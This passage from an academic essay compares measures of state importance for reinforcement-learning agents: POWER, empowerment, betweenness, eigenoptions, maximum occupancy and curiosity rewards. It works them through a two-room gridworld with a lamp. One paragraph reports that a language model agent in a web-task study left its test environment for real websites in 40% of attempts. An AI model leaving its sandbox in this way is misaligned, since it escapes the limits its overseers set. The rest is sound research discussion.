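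A state can therefore matter for most possible goals but hardly at all for the goals that anyone has. In the two rooms, if every visitor wants only to bet on the lamp, L1 matters more than it does on average over random rewards.

Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, complains that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. POWER isn't trivial in this way. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one option keeps three endings open and has a POWER of 3/4, while another leads to only two of them and has a POWER of 2/3. The second option is still best for two-thirds of the rewards, because seeking more POWER would be a detour. Ranking states by their average benefit can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by how many goals they suit best.

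### A ranking without an average

Some situations can be compared without a distribution over goals. In Tarsney's simplest definition, one situation gives an agent more power than another if the agent could bring about everything it could in the other situation, and something else as well. Whatever the agent wants, it can do at least as well in the more powerful situation. Survival roughly fits this definition, because a living agent could usually get the same result as if it were dead by doing nothing. The asteroid therefore matters a lot to almost any agent it would kill.

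The door (D) passes this test in one case, when an agent has two moves left and cares only about where it ends up. From D it can reach all seven places, from L3 or R1 five, and from any other place four. No such agent would therefore be worse off at D than elsewhere, however it values the seven places. With one move left, the agent can reach a place from D that it can't reach from L2, and the reverse is also true, so neither outranks the other. With four or more moves left, all seven places tie.

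Like Blackwell's order, this ranking is reliable but leaves many pairs of options undecided. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that is useful to agents in general can rank every pair without information about the agents' goals.

### Without reward, or for many rewards

We can work out the door's advantage from the map without knowing what any agent wants, so in that sense the advantage is a fact about the building. The door would be useful for many errands even if nobody ever ran one, much as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

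But all of these calculations measure how much an agent with preferences would gain or lose. If every reward function in the distribution gives all seven places the same reward, the places all have the same POWER. The door's extra options don't make an indifferent agent any better off. So POWER measures importance for many reward functions, and Frankfurt could accept every number in the table and still deny that the door is important in a world where nobody cares about anything.

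Importance for many rewards may be enough for a robot that is waiting for its first assignment. Somebody will eventually give it a goal, so until then it has a reason to keep track of whatever most goals would require. It still needs some idea of which goals are likely and which differences between states could matter to the people who set them.

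## Importance measured by control and by position

An agent that doesn't know its future goals can still keep its options open, and we can count its options without listing any goals. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, and they can decide this without imagining every occasion when they might need it.

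### Counting what an agent can bring about

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure of control called empowerment. It treats an agent's actions as a message and what the agent senses later as the signal received. If an agent has a hundred actions but they all lead to the same sensation, it can't send any information, so its empowerment is zero. If it can reliably bring about either of two situations that it can tell apart, its empowerment is one bit.

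For an agent that starts in state s, takes a sequence of n actions A and ends in state S′, empowerment is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here I is mutual information, and the maximum, taken over all ways of choosing the actions, is what information theory calls the capacity of the channel from A to S′. Because of this maximum, empowerment measures what the agent could do, whatever it does. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) separates the formula into two parts, the variety of states the agent can reach and its certainty about where it is going. An agent at L3 whose buttons all sent it to a random neighbouring place would have variety but no certainty, so its one-step empowerment would be zero.

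If actions always succeed, they completely determine S′. The information is then just the uncertainty about S′ before we know the actions, which is greatest when every reachable state is equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of reachable states. In the two rooms, the numbers of places and bits are:

| Steps | L1 | L3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (1.58 bits) | 4 (2 bits) | 3 (1.58 bits) |
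| 2 | 4 (2 bits) | 5 (2.32 bits) | 7 (2.81 bits) |
| 3 | 5 (2.32 bits) | 7 (2.81 bits) | 7 (2.81 bits) |
| 4 | 7 (2.81 bits) | 7 (2.81 bits) | 7 (2.81 bits) |

L3 ranks first with one step, and the door (D) ranks first with two. They tie with three steps, and all places tie with four or more. POWER also ranked L3 first for short-sighted agents, because both measures increase with the number of places an agent can choose from.

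Klyubin and colleagues found that in a maze of 100 cells, the cells with high empowerment over several steps tended to have a short average distance to the other cells. Two-step empowerment follows the same pattern in the two rooms, where the average distance to the other places is 1.67 steps from D, 1.83 from L3 and 2.5 from L1. An agent can therefore learn something about the whole map from its immediate surroundings, although Salge and colleagues point out that nobody knows how generally this holds.

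At long horizons, an agent that can reach everything has no reason to prefer one place to another. This tie has been called the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". A sensor that records every past action also causes a tie, because each sequence of actions then leads to a different state.

The tie applies only to the agent's position. Events can still differ in importance, as they did with POWER. An agent in the left room loses 1.22 bits if the doorway is bricked up, but only 0.22 bits if L2 is lost.

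### Shortest paths through a doorway

Another approach is to look for places that connect other places. *Betweenness* adds up, over all pairs of places s and t, the fraction of shortest paths from s to t that pass through a third place v:

b(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) / σ(s, t)

Here σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s, t | v) is the number that pass through v. The door lies on the shortest path between each of the three places on the left and each of the three on the right, so it scores 9. L3 lies on the shortest path from either L1 or L2 to any of D, R1, R2 and R3, so it scores 8. R1 also scores 8, by symmetry. The other places score 0.

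A small change to the layout can remove the door's lead. If a wall separated L1 from L2, trips between them would go through L3, and L3 would tie with D. *Skill characterization based on betweenness* (Şimşek and Barto, 2008) reports that in a larger two-room grid, the squares on either side of the doorway scored slightly higher than the doorway.

Şimşek and Barto used betweenness to choose subgoals, which are intermediate states that an agent learns to reach before it needs them. They chose states whose betweenness was at least as high as that of their immediate neighbours. Many earlier programs had instead looked for "bottlenecks", variously defined as states that agents often visit on successful attempts or as borders between tightly connected areas. Şimşek and Barto set 100 tasks with random goals in three simulated environments. Agents with skills for reaching the subgoals learned much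 faster than agents with only basic moves, while skills for reaching random states helped much less.

This is good evidence that bottlenecks are useful for tasks with random starts and destinations. But betweenness already assumes such tasks, because it counts every pair of start and destination equally. Şimşek and Barto's full formula weights each path so that it can take the reward into account. For noughts and crosses, they counted only the paths that ended in a win. The highest-scoring position was one from which the agent could threaten to win in two ways at once. In another grid, making the penalty for leaving some squares a hundred times as large created two doorway-like subgoals, even though the connections between squares hadn't changed.

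### Predicted visits and the line between the rooms

Much of the later work starts from the *successor representation*, which describes each state by what tends to follow it. Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, define it as the expected number of visits to each state s′, with later visits discounted:

Ψ(s, s′) = E[number of visits to s′, discounted by γ per step, starting from s]

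Suppose an agent wanders at random through the two rooms and γ is 0.9. Starting from L1, it can expect about 7.6 discounted visits to the left room, 1.0 to the door and 1.4 to the right room. From D, the figures are 3.7, 2.6 and 3.7. L1 and L2 have almost the same representation because the same places tend to follow them.

Learning the expected visits to each state doesn't require a reward. If a reward is added later, multiplying each state's expected visits by its reward and summing the results gives the value function for the agent's current way of acting. But the visits depend on that way of acting, and they don't single out the door, D. In the long run, a wandering agent spends 17% of its time at each of L3 and R1 and 13% at each of the other five places, including D.

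The door does stand out in the second eigenvector of the successor representation. An eigenvector gives each place a number such that the average number one step later is always the same fraction of the present one. The first eigenvector gives every place the same number. The second is

L1 = 4, L2 = 4, L3 = 3, D = 0, R1 = −3, R2 = −4, R3 = −4

From L1, the agent moves next to L1, L2 or L3, whose values of 4, 4 and 3 average 11/3, or 11/12 of L1's value. At every other place too, the average value after one move is 11/12 of the current value. Because this fraction is so close to 1, the pattern fades more slowly than any other difference between places. As the agent wanders, its position therefore carries information about which room it started in for longer than any other information about its starting place. D lies exactly on the boundary between the rooms.

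Machado and colleagues instead mostly use the places with the highest or lowest numbers. Their *eigenoptions* are skills that take an agent to these places, here L1 or L2 on one side and R2 or R3 on the other. In a grid of four rooms, the eigenoptions from the second eigenvector lead to opposite corners. *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that the first four eigenoptions did not end at doorways but the fifth did, and that eigenoptions were often more useful than skills for reaching bottlenecks.

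*Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017) notes that skills that seek bottlenecks can harm learning. This is probably because an agent that keeps jumping to a doorway spends less time in the far corners. *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (2025) describes a cycle in which an agent builds up eigenoptions gradually. The agent gathers data, learns the successor representation, turns an eigenvector into a reward and learns a new skill, which it can use to gather more data.

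We can therefore use the same eigenvector to identify either the door or the places farthest from it. The right choice depends on whether the agent needs to cross between the rooms or explore them.

### Change, spread and open paths

Two simpler measures come directly from a model's predictions: the average size of the change an action makes and the spread of outcomes across the available actions. Both require a way to measure the distance between states.

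Whether the door (D) comes first depends on how we measure distance. If we use the eigenvector's numbers as positions on a line, the average change is 2 at D, 1.25 at L3 and 0.33 at L1, and the variances of the outcomes are 6, 2.7 and 0.2, so D comes first on both measures. If we instead treat every place as equally far from every other, L3 and R1 come first on both, and D ties with L2.

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents act to keep as many future paths open as they can, and then use those paths. Under this *maximum occupancy principle*, the value of a state is

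V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

Here H(A | s) is the unpredictability of the agent's choice of action, and H(S′ | s, a) is the unpredictability of the result. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes the total, and the weights α and β set how much each kind of unpredictability counts. Death has a value of zero because it leaves only one path. Food is valuable because it lets the agent keep moving.

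In one simulation, a mouse following the occupancy principle led a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded just for staying alive went clockwise about 90% of the time. In a four-room world, an agent that maximised empowerment moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. It sought a place where many actions were possible, whereas an agent following the occupancy principle actually carried out many different actions.

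With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, the values in the two rooms are 12.22 for L3 and R1, 12.05 for D and 11.93 for the rest. L3 and R1 have the highest values because they offer the most moves.

### A lamp that nobody can control

Now suppose the agent earns a point whenever it leaves L1 while the lamp is green. The best plan is to wait at L1 while the lamp is red, leave when it turns green and come straight back. With γ = 0.9, this is worth 3.45 points on average to an agent starting at L1. An agent that can't see the colour does best to leave every time, which is worth only 2.63. The colour is therefore worth watching, even though the agent can't affect it.

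None of the measures treats red differently from green. The agent can reach the same places whatever the colour, so its empowerment is the same. Klyubin and colleagues found something similar with a box that an agent couldn't move. The box blocked some paths and slightly lowered the agent's empowerment nearby, but they called a sensor for its position "useless". When the agent could push the box, sensing its position raised empowerment from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79.

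Including the lamp in the map divides each place's betweenness equally between the two colours. The lamp's flips add to the size of the change in state, but by the same amount everywhere. They also count under the occupancy principle if β is positive. If the lamp flickered only while the agent was at L1, a positive β would make L1 more attractive because of the randomness, not the points. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues saw this kind of attraction when they made one of the four rooms noisy, although agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time there.

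Something an agent can't control can still affect its empowerment by changing its options. If a red lamp meant that the door was locked, the one-step empowerment of L3 would fall from 2 bits to 1.58 whenever the lamp was red. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that being eaten by a predator reduces empowerment to zero, because no action makes a difference afterwards. As it is, the lamp doesn't change empowerment because it affects the agent's points but not its options.

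A defender of empowerment could add the points to the state. Over two steps from L1 with a green lamp, the agent can reliably end up at L1 with or without a point, or at L2, L3 or D with a point. It can also leave on the second step, when the colour is uncertain, which adds the equivalent of half an outcome, for a total of 5.5 outcomes, or 2.46 bits. If the lamp is red, two steps are too few for the agent to return to L1 with a point, which leaves 4.5 outcomes, or 2.17 bits. Empowerment now distinguishes the colours, but only because we have included the reward in what the agent senses.

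### One place or ten

For the second test, we again change only the description of the building, as we did when we split L2 in two. This time we divide R3 into ten tiles, all adjacent to one another and to R1 and R2. Before the change, an agent at either R1 or L3 could reach four states in one step, for an empowerment of 2 bits. An agent at R1 can now reach 13, for 3.70 bits, while the empowerment at L3 is still 2 bits.

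The other measures also change. The betweenness of R1 rises to 44, ahead of D at 36 and L3 at 26. The second eigenvector is no longer zero at D. Scaled so that L1 is still 4, it is about 1.8 at D and about −0.15 at R1, so the line between the rooms has moved almost to R1. The occupancy principle ranks the right room higher because it now offers more actions, even though nothing worth having has been added to the building.

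de Cothi and Barry (2020), in *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, raise this problem for models of how the brain represents space. They call the division of space into separate positions "subjective", and build their model on cells that respond to boundaries instead.

One way to stop extra tiles from counting is to compare the agent's choices with a default way of acting, so that having more actions no longer raises a state's value. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider this but reject it, because they want their agents to prefer places with more actions. In the two rooms, with β at zero, the comparison would also remove the ranking, because the agent could always follow the default and every place would have a value of zero.

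### Estimating empowerment in language model agents

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that calculating empowerment exactly soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimate a related quantity for agents that browse websites and use software tools. They train a neural network to recognise which later observation followed an earlier one, with and without the agent's action as input. The more the action improves the network's accuracy, the more influence the agent has. This estimate measures the control an agent actually exercises, whereas Klyubin and colleagues' definition measures the most it could exercise.

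In one experiment, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage an online shop. Logging in was much like passing through a door, but it earned no reward and no one had labelled it as important. Typing valid login details still scored an average of 0.268 bits, while invalid attempts scored −0.094. (True mutual information can't be negative, but the estimate is approximate.) The password accounted for most of the difference, since a valid username is no use without it.

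The researchers also compared four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on four kinds of web task. In three of them, models with higher estimated empowerment tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. With so few models, those correlations are weaker evidence than they look, and the correlation across all the web tasks was only 0.39. In the fourth, online shopping, there was no clear relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could navigate the shop but struggled to reason about prices.

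Two of the failures resemble the ten tiles. On the Reddit tasks, one model left the test environment for real websites in 40% of its attempts. The wide variety of pages available there gave it a high score, though it did badly at the tasks. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages, so they scored higher than a larger model. The error messages were distinguishable outcomes of the models' actions, but producing them served no purpose.

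### Whether a choice of description is a purpose

To calculate empowerment, someone has to choose a horizon, a set of actions and a description of the outcomes. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines empowerment only for a fixed starting state, horizon and rule for turning states into outputs. The choice of outputs can closely resemble a goal. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a sensor as selecting "the components the agent seeks to control". Salge and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants an agent to concentrate on changing its location could calculate its empowerment from a location sensor alone.

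Even so, they call empowerment task-independent, because it depends on the agent's body and surroundings and not on a particular goal. On this view, the body and surroundings also determine whether R3 counts as one place or ten. If the agent always lands on a random tile when it aims for R3, it can't use the tiles to send a message, so R1 again has four outcomes and 2 bits. If the agent can hit each tile and tell them apart, R3 gives it ten outcomes. The body can also limit the horizon. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* counts only the action sequences that an agent has the resources to carry out, so an agent with enough energy for one move would have a one-step horizon.

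Some evidence suggests that sensors needn't be chosen by hand. Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to find the sensor layouts that gave an agent the most empowerment. The best layout indicated the agent's position when it was near the centre of its world, but only the direction of the centre when it was far away. The researchers still had to choose the agent's possible actions and apply a small penalty for each sensor.

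This is a good answer to the charge that the description is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that more control makes a state more important. A steadier foot would raise the empowerment of R1 without giving the agent any reason to stand on one tile instead of another. More extremely, Kahane's device for moving lifeless planets would give its owners 100 bits of empowerment if it could put each of a hundred planets into either of two orbits and they could see the result. Complete freedom of movement in the two rooms gives only 2.81 bits, but most people would rather be able to leave a room than move lifeless planets.

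Salge and colleagues treat control as a sign of how prepared an organism is, not as valuable in itself. They treat preparedness, in turn, as a sign of how well the organism is likely to survive and reproduce. They also acknowledge that an agent seeking empowerment won't look for a goal that lies in a place with few options. Song and colleagues similarly point out that one good job offer can be worth more than several bad ones. We can count the offers without knowing what the applicant wants, but we need to know that to say which offer matters.

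## Importance measured by curiosity

An agent can count its options only if it knows where its actions lead, and it has to explore to find out. Researchers have designed several rewards that make agents explore even without any other reward. These rewards depend on what the agent has seen and can predict, so they change as it learns. Each implies a ranking in which a state is important for as long as it is new to the agent or the agent can still learn from it.

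### Four measures of curiosity

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, define three common measures for an agent that learns by counting. The agent records how often each action in each state has led to each next state, and estimates the transition probabilities as

P̂(s′ | s, a) = (C(s, a, s′) + 1/N) / (C(s, a) + 1)

Here C is a count and N is the number of possible next states. With no experience, the agent treats every next state as equally likely.

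*Novelty* depends only on visits. Apart from a small correction for states the agent has never seen, it is

novelty(s) = −log₂(share of past visits that went to s)

*Surprise* is prediction error, and it depends on how unlikely the agent thought the outcome was:

surprise = −log₂ P̂(s′ | s, a)

*Information gain* is the size of the change in the agent's beliefs. It compares the estimated probabilities of all the possible next states before and after the observation:

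information gain = Σ P̂_old log₂(P̂_old / P̂_new)

An unlikely event that leaves the estimates almost where they were is surprising but carries little information gain.

*Learning progress* is the old model's prediction error minus the new model's. Jürgen Schmidhuber used prediction error as a reward in one paper from 1991 and learning progress in another. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) extends the idea to anything an observer can learn to describe more briefly. The interestingness of data is how fast the number of bits the observer needs to store them is falling. For example, Newton's law of gravity allowed a large reduction, because one short formula covers countless observations of falling objects.

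On this view, a dark room and a screen of white noise are equally boring. The room is completely predictable and the noise is completely unpredictable, so an observer can't get better at predicting either. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) develops a similar view, the learning progress hypothesis, with experiments on robots that learn in stages, as children do.

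### What the measures do with the lamp

Suppose an agent stands at L1 and keeps predicting the lamp's next colour. Compare this with an agent learning that the move from L3 towards the door leads to D. At first, the two colours seem equally likely to the first agent and the seven places seem equally likely to the second. Before its 101st observation, the first agent has seen each colour 50 times. In bits, the measures are:

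| | Lamp, 1st time | Lamp, 101st time | Move to D, 1st time | Move to D, 101st time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1 | 1 | 2.81 | 0.01 |
| Information gain | 0.21 | 0.00007 | 0.57 | under 0.000001 |
| Learning progress | 0.58 | 0.014 | 2 | 0.0001 |

The move becomes predictable, so all three measures fall towards zero. The lamp's surprise stays at 1 bit because nothing the agent learns helps it predict a fair coin. Once it knows the building, an agent that seeks surprise will therefore go to L1 and stay there. The lamp's information gain and learning progress, however, fall to zero once the agent knows the odds.

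But the 0.58 bits of progress on the first flash are misleading, because they come from memorising a random outcome. The formula scores the new model on the same flash that the agent has just learned from. After one green flash, the agent gives green a probability of 0.75. This makes the flash it has already seen less surprising, but it raises the average surprise of the next one from 1 bit to 1.21.

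Novelty is different because it never runs out. After a long random walk through the two rooms, D and L2 have a novelty of 2.94 bits, and L3 and R1, which the agent visits more often, have 2.52. A patient agent that seeks novelty will try to see every state equally often. If it counts "L1 with a red lamp" and "L1 with a green lamp" as different states, it will spend a quarter of its time at L1 and an eighth at each of the other places. If we leave out the lamp and divide R3 into ten tiles, it will spend 62.5% of its time on those tiles. As with empowerment, the ranking depends on how finely we describe the building.

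The door (D) ranks first while the agent has explored only one room. Whatever there is to learn on the far side is one step closer from D than from L3, and two steps closer than from L1 or L2. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 10% less from L3 than from D, and 19% less from L1 or L2. D ranks first whichever room the agent explored first. Once the agent has explored both rooms, its world model is perfect and there is nothing left to learn, so information gain ranks all places equally, including D and L2.

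### The noisy television

Researchers call the lamp's problem the noisy TV, after a television that shows random static. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents' only reward was the error in their predictions, and they received neither the score nor a signal that a game had ended. The best version predicted features from a network trained to work out which action the agent had just taken. It scored higher than random players in 75% of the Atari games.

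In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the game goes on. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict easily. Death was just another transition to the agent, "to be avoided only if it is boring", so it tried to stay alive.

These results suggest that curiosity can find much of what matters in a game without access to the score. Burda and colleagues also offer an explanation that gives more credit to game designers, who are good at arranging levels that draw players forward and may already have put the interesting things on the path to a high score. In a few games, including Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than agents that acted at random.

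The researchers also built two versions of a three-dimensional maze, one with a television that the agent could control. They used the maze to show that an agent that can create its own randomness can keep rewarding itself without making progress.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) reduced the problem to a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always showed the same picture of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the right half showed a new random picture on every visit. The agents started on the boundary and had 35,000 steps to learn to predict the pictures. The experimenters then measured the average error on the left half. An agent that guessed halfway between black and white for every pixel would have an error of 7.07.

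Agents that moved at random ended with an error of 2.35. Agents that sought surprise ended with 7.11. They learned nothing useful because they spent almost all their time with the noise. Agents that sought one-step learning progress ended with 2.94, which is also worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang explain that a single observation gives a poor estimate of how much error will remain after training.

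Their own method trains a second network to estimate that remaining error, and rewards the agent for the difference:

reward = current error − error that no further training will remove

For the lamp, this means subtracting 1 bit from the surprise, which leaves zero on average once the agent knows the odds. The method reduced the error on the grid to 1.86, and the agents spent 71% of their last 5,000 steps in the half they could learn. When the experimenters supplied the true noise levels, the error was 1.74 and the agents spent 95% of those steps in the learnable half. However, wandering is unusually effective on an open grid, and how well the method works in a more complicated world is still unknown.

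Another way to make learning progress less noisy is to compare the current model's error with the *expected* error of the previous model. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) does this and proves that, under certain assumptions, its reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero. The paper also describes the reward as rising with information gain, but the theorem shows only that information gain can't exceed a constant times the reward.

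One test used a version of Mountain Car with an extra control that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. Without this control, agents that sought learning progress reached 77% of the regions of the state space, and four of the six rival methods reached more. With it, they reached 67%, more than any rival, while the coverage of agents that sought prediction error fell from 91% to 13%. Protection against noise therefore came with less exploration when there was no noise, although with only five runs per method the smaller differences may be due to chance.

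What counts as noise also depends on the learner. Schmidhuber's ideal agent gets bored with data that would take too much effort to compress, and Bhaskara and Wang's second network treats whatever the model can't learn in practice as random. An encrypted message would be noise to an agent without the key but interesting to one that had it. Schmidhuber accepts this and calls interestingness subjective.

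### The best measure depends on the world and the purpose

Psychologists have explained people's exploration by novelty in some experiments, and by surprise, information gain, learning progress or empowerment in others. Gruaz and colleagues suspected that differences between the experiments explained the different findings. They wrote a program that generates environments of 100 states, with corridors, rooms and sometimes a special room. A "sink" is easy to enter and hard to leave, a "source" has exits to distant places, and in a "stochastic" room actions sometimes go wrong.

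They compared novelty, surprise, information gain, one-step empowerment, the maximum occupancy principle and a measure that favours states that are hard to reach except from the agent's current position. They judged the agents on how quickly they found every state, how accurate their models became and how evenly they visited the states.

Across 135 classes of environment, information gain was on average best for finding states and building an accurate model, and novelty was best for visiting states evenly. But the ranking changed with the layout. With a sink, novelty was the quickest way to find new states, because agents that tried every action kept falling back into the sink. With a source, novelty was bad for model accuracy, because an agent has to return to the source many times to learn where each exit leads. Novelty did well when the states formed a line and badly when they branched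 like a tree. Agents that sought surprise ended up in the stochastic room, much as they would at the lamp.

Empowerment did badly throughout because the agents calculated it from their own estimates. Actions with unknown results seemed to give no control, so the agents stayed where they had already been. Gruaz and colleagues point out that this test was unfair because the inventors of empowerment assumed that the agent already knew how its world worked.

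An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best score on all three criteria. The researchers then hid a reward in each environment. Information gain helped most when the reward was there from the start, or when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent was told where to look. Novelty helped most when the reward appeared late and unannounced, because novelty-seeking agents had never stopped checking everywhere. The agents had perfect memories, so the study doesn't show what an agent with limited memory should keep.

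The comparison changes again when the world is dangerous. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, built a grid with walls, slippery ice and lava that killed the agent. They first used tabular agents, which count transitions between positions the experimenters have defined. In runs of 10,000 steps, agents that sought information gain discovered the most but often died, because they kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. Agents that sought empowerment never died but hardly left the starting point. Adding the two rewards together gave more discoveries per death than either alone.

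The second agent, Dreamer, learns its own description of the world from images. Mantiuk and colleagues trained it without outside rewards in four kinds of grid, which were either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. They then tested it in new layouts with a goal to reach. Novelty and information gain worked better in the predictable grids, and empowerment worked better in the random ones. Combinations of information gain and empowerment were generally at least as good as either alone.

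In the random but harmless grids, the Dreamer agent that sought information gain became fixated on walls that moved unpredictably. Mantiuk and colleagues note that theory would not predict this. It may have happened because the formula they had to use for Dreamer compares the agent's beliefs about the present state before and after looking, rather than its beliefs about the rules. Before each look at the lamp, the agent gives each colour a probability of 1/2, and afterwards it is certain, so this version of information gain always stays at 1 bit.

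Novelty also failed in an unexpected way, because Dreamer's description of the world kept changing slightly as it learned. Familiar places continued to look new, so the agent explored very little.

### A catastrophe with nothing left to learn

These experiments treat curiosity as a way to learn, and most of the measures work well for learning in at least one setting. They have a deeper problem as measures of importance, because something can still matter a great deal when there is nothing left to learn about it.

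Suppose a button at R3 always burns down the building and the agent with it, and the agent's model already predicts this perfectly. Pressing the button would produce no surprise, information gain or learning progress. Novelty is a worse measure here, because the agent has never been in the burning building and unvisited states count as the most novel.

A curious agent may avoid the fire because it would end its learning, much as the Breakout agents avoided dying, but this reason lasts only while the agent has more to learn. Gruaz and colleagues show that an agent that seeks information gain ends up choosing its actions at random, because eventually no action yields any information. At that point it has no reason to avoid pressing the button. Even before then, the fire would matter to the agent only because it would interrupt learning.

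The bet that awards a point for leaving L1 when the lamp is green is a less dramatic example. The lamp's colour stays worth watching for as long as the bet lasts, but an agent that knows the odds learns nothing about the rules by looking again. Dreamer's version of information gain would still reward looking, but the reward would be the same if there were no bet.

Curiosity can also give too much weight to trivial things. Suppose the lamp repeats an arbitrary sequence of 1,000 colours. An agent with enough memory can learn the sequence, which takes about 1,000 bits to store. The map of the two rooms contains 23 moves, each with at most seven possible results, so it takes no more than about 65 bits. The agent therefore has about fifteen times as much to learn from the lamp as from the whole building, although the colours affect nothing else. Learning them is like counting the blades of grass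 in Kahane's example, which someone could do without having any reason to.

Schmidhuber distinguishes interestingness from the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, and says that the real goal of many systems is to solve externally given problems. He recommends building in curiosity because a better explanation of the past usually helps with those problems, though he admits that this ignores the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". Oudeyer similarly argues that curiosity helps organisms solve hard problems whose rewards are rare or misleading. Both therefore defend curiosity partly because it is useful for other aims.

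### Why this reward and not another

Even if curiosity ranked states sensibly, a curiosity-driven agent would still be maximising a reward. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, call intrinsic motivation a "band-aid fix", partly because the agent still pursues a single number and what it learns still depends on its environment. They propose that an agent should instead seek control over its own store of knowledge, so that it can adapt that knowledge to new tasks. But their formula for this control is itself an intrinsic reward, and they filter new knowledge by whether it has been useful for a task.

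We can therefore ask why an agent should have this reward rather than another. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) describe the regress this question leads to. An animal walks to a well because it is thirsty, but something has to determine when thirst takes priority over hunger. If a higher goal determines this, something has to determine when that goal applies, and so on. The paper calls this the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, an imaginary little man inside the head who would need another little man inside his own.

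Their solution is a single objective that never changes and is never satisfied. An animal's thirst comes and goes, and drinking serves the objective by keeping the animal able to pursue it. They favour the maximum occupancy principle as this objective.

This can explain how an animal manages its goals without a further goal above them, but not why the regress should stop at that objective. Frankfurt's regress has the same gap. Moreno-Bote and colleagues discuss several candidate objectives, each of which leads to absurd behaviour at the extreme. A seeker of information gain might watch static for ever in case it contained a message, while a follower of the occupancy principle might never leave a roulette table with enough different bets. They list the choice between the theories as an open question.

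They also distinguish the two kinds of reward formally. An extrinsic reward r(s, a) depends only on the state and the action, whereas an intrinsic reward r(s, a, π) also depends on the agent's policy π, so a change of policy can change the reward for the same state and action. By this test, some curiosity rewards stop being intrinsic when learning ends. Once the model of the two rooms is complete, the surprise reward averages 1 bit for each look at the lamp and is zero for any other observation, whatever the agent's policy. It then defines an ordinary task, which is to go to the lamp and stay there. Information gain doesn't define such a task, but only because it becomes zero everywhere.

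### Rewards that evolution selected

In 2010, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg gave an evolutionary answer, which *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) summarises as the view that evolution supplies a general intrinsic reward that serves fitness. During its life, an animal learns to do whatever brings it this reward. Over many generations, animals whose intrinsic rewards lead to more surviving offspring become more common. The reward itself needn't be for producing offspring, and an animal can be curious without knowing what purpose curiosity serves.

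The simulations by Gruaz and colleagues have the same structure, with the experimenters' criteria in place of fitness. Their results suggest that no single kind of curiosity would work best in every habitat. If the evolutionary answer is right, what an animal finds interesting depends partly on what helped its ancestors survive and reproduce.

Biologists call curiosity the proximate cause of exploring and reproductive success the ultimate cause. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* points out that a proximate cause can stop serving the ultimate one. If circumstances change, a drive that evolved because it helped an animal may harm it, as when a moth flies to a lamp.

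*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that in artificial intelligence an engineer takes evolution's place and supplies the reward. Engineers usually have a purpose in mind, but evolution doesn't. Fitness explains why the animal has its drive, though neither the animal nor anyone else is trying to achieve fitness. The evolutionary answer therefore explains where the reward came from, but not whether the things rewarded are important. A defender of value-dependence would still want to know what is good about them.

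### Whether a reward for knowledge is a task

A defender of curiosity can reply that a reward that refers only to the agent's knowledge isn't a task. Aubret and colleagues quote a definition from Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan that makes this more precise. Under this definition, an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever they are about ("independently of their semantics").

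We can test this in the two rooms by swapping labels. If we swap the names L1 and R3, or red and green, information gain gives the same reward for the same experiences, but a task such as "go to R3" would send the agent somewhere else. A designer can also put a curious agent into a building that nobody has described, whereas a task has to refer to something in the building.

This difference is enough for someone who only wants to avoid giving the agent an outside goal, but it doesn't remove aims altogether. A second agent with the same model but no interest in learning would have no reason to attend to anything the curious agent attends to. Frankfurt could say that the curious agent cares about knowledge, and that other things become important to it as sources of knowledge.

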